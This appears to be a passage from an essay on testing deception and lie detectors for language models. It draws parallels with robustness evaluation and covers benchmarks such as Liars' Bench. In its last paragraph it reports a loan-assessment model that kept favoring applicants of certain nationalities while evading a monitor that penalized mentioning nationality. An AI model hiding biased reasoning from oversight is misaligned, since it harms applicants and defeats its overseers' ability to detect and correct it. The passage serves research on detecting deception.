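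Without ε, one of the sanity checks for image defenses also stops working. An attack that can change an image without limit must always succeed, so a failure reveals a bug in the test. But a perfect lie detector would catch every lie however far the model had drifted, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack could be poor or the detector could be good. Trying the attack on a weak detector first therefore matters more.

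Lie detection also has no standard set of attacks like AutoAttack, which searches for new mistakes in each classifier it tests. The nearest equivalents are collections of recorded lies, such as *Liars' Bench* and EleutherAI's 28 tests, which contain 6,168 examples. These lies stay the same for every detector, and developers can tune their detectors to them. EleutherAI found that two entries could differ by only a few thousandths of AUROC on the contest's leaderboard but behave very differently on a type of deception that was new to both.

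Automatic ground truth is the hardest thing to replace, because somebody has to determine whether the statements that got past the detector are still lies. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was trained to assess loan applications and rewarded for favoring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalized the model for mentioning nationality, but the model learned to favor those applicants without alerting the monitor. The researchers could not tell whether the model was deliberately hiding something or had only acquired a habit, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should have flagged it.
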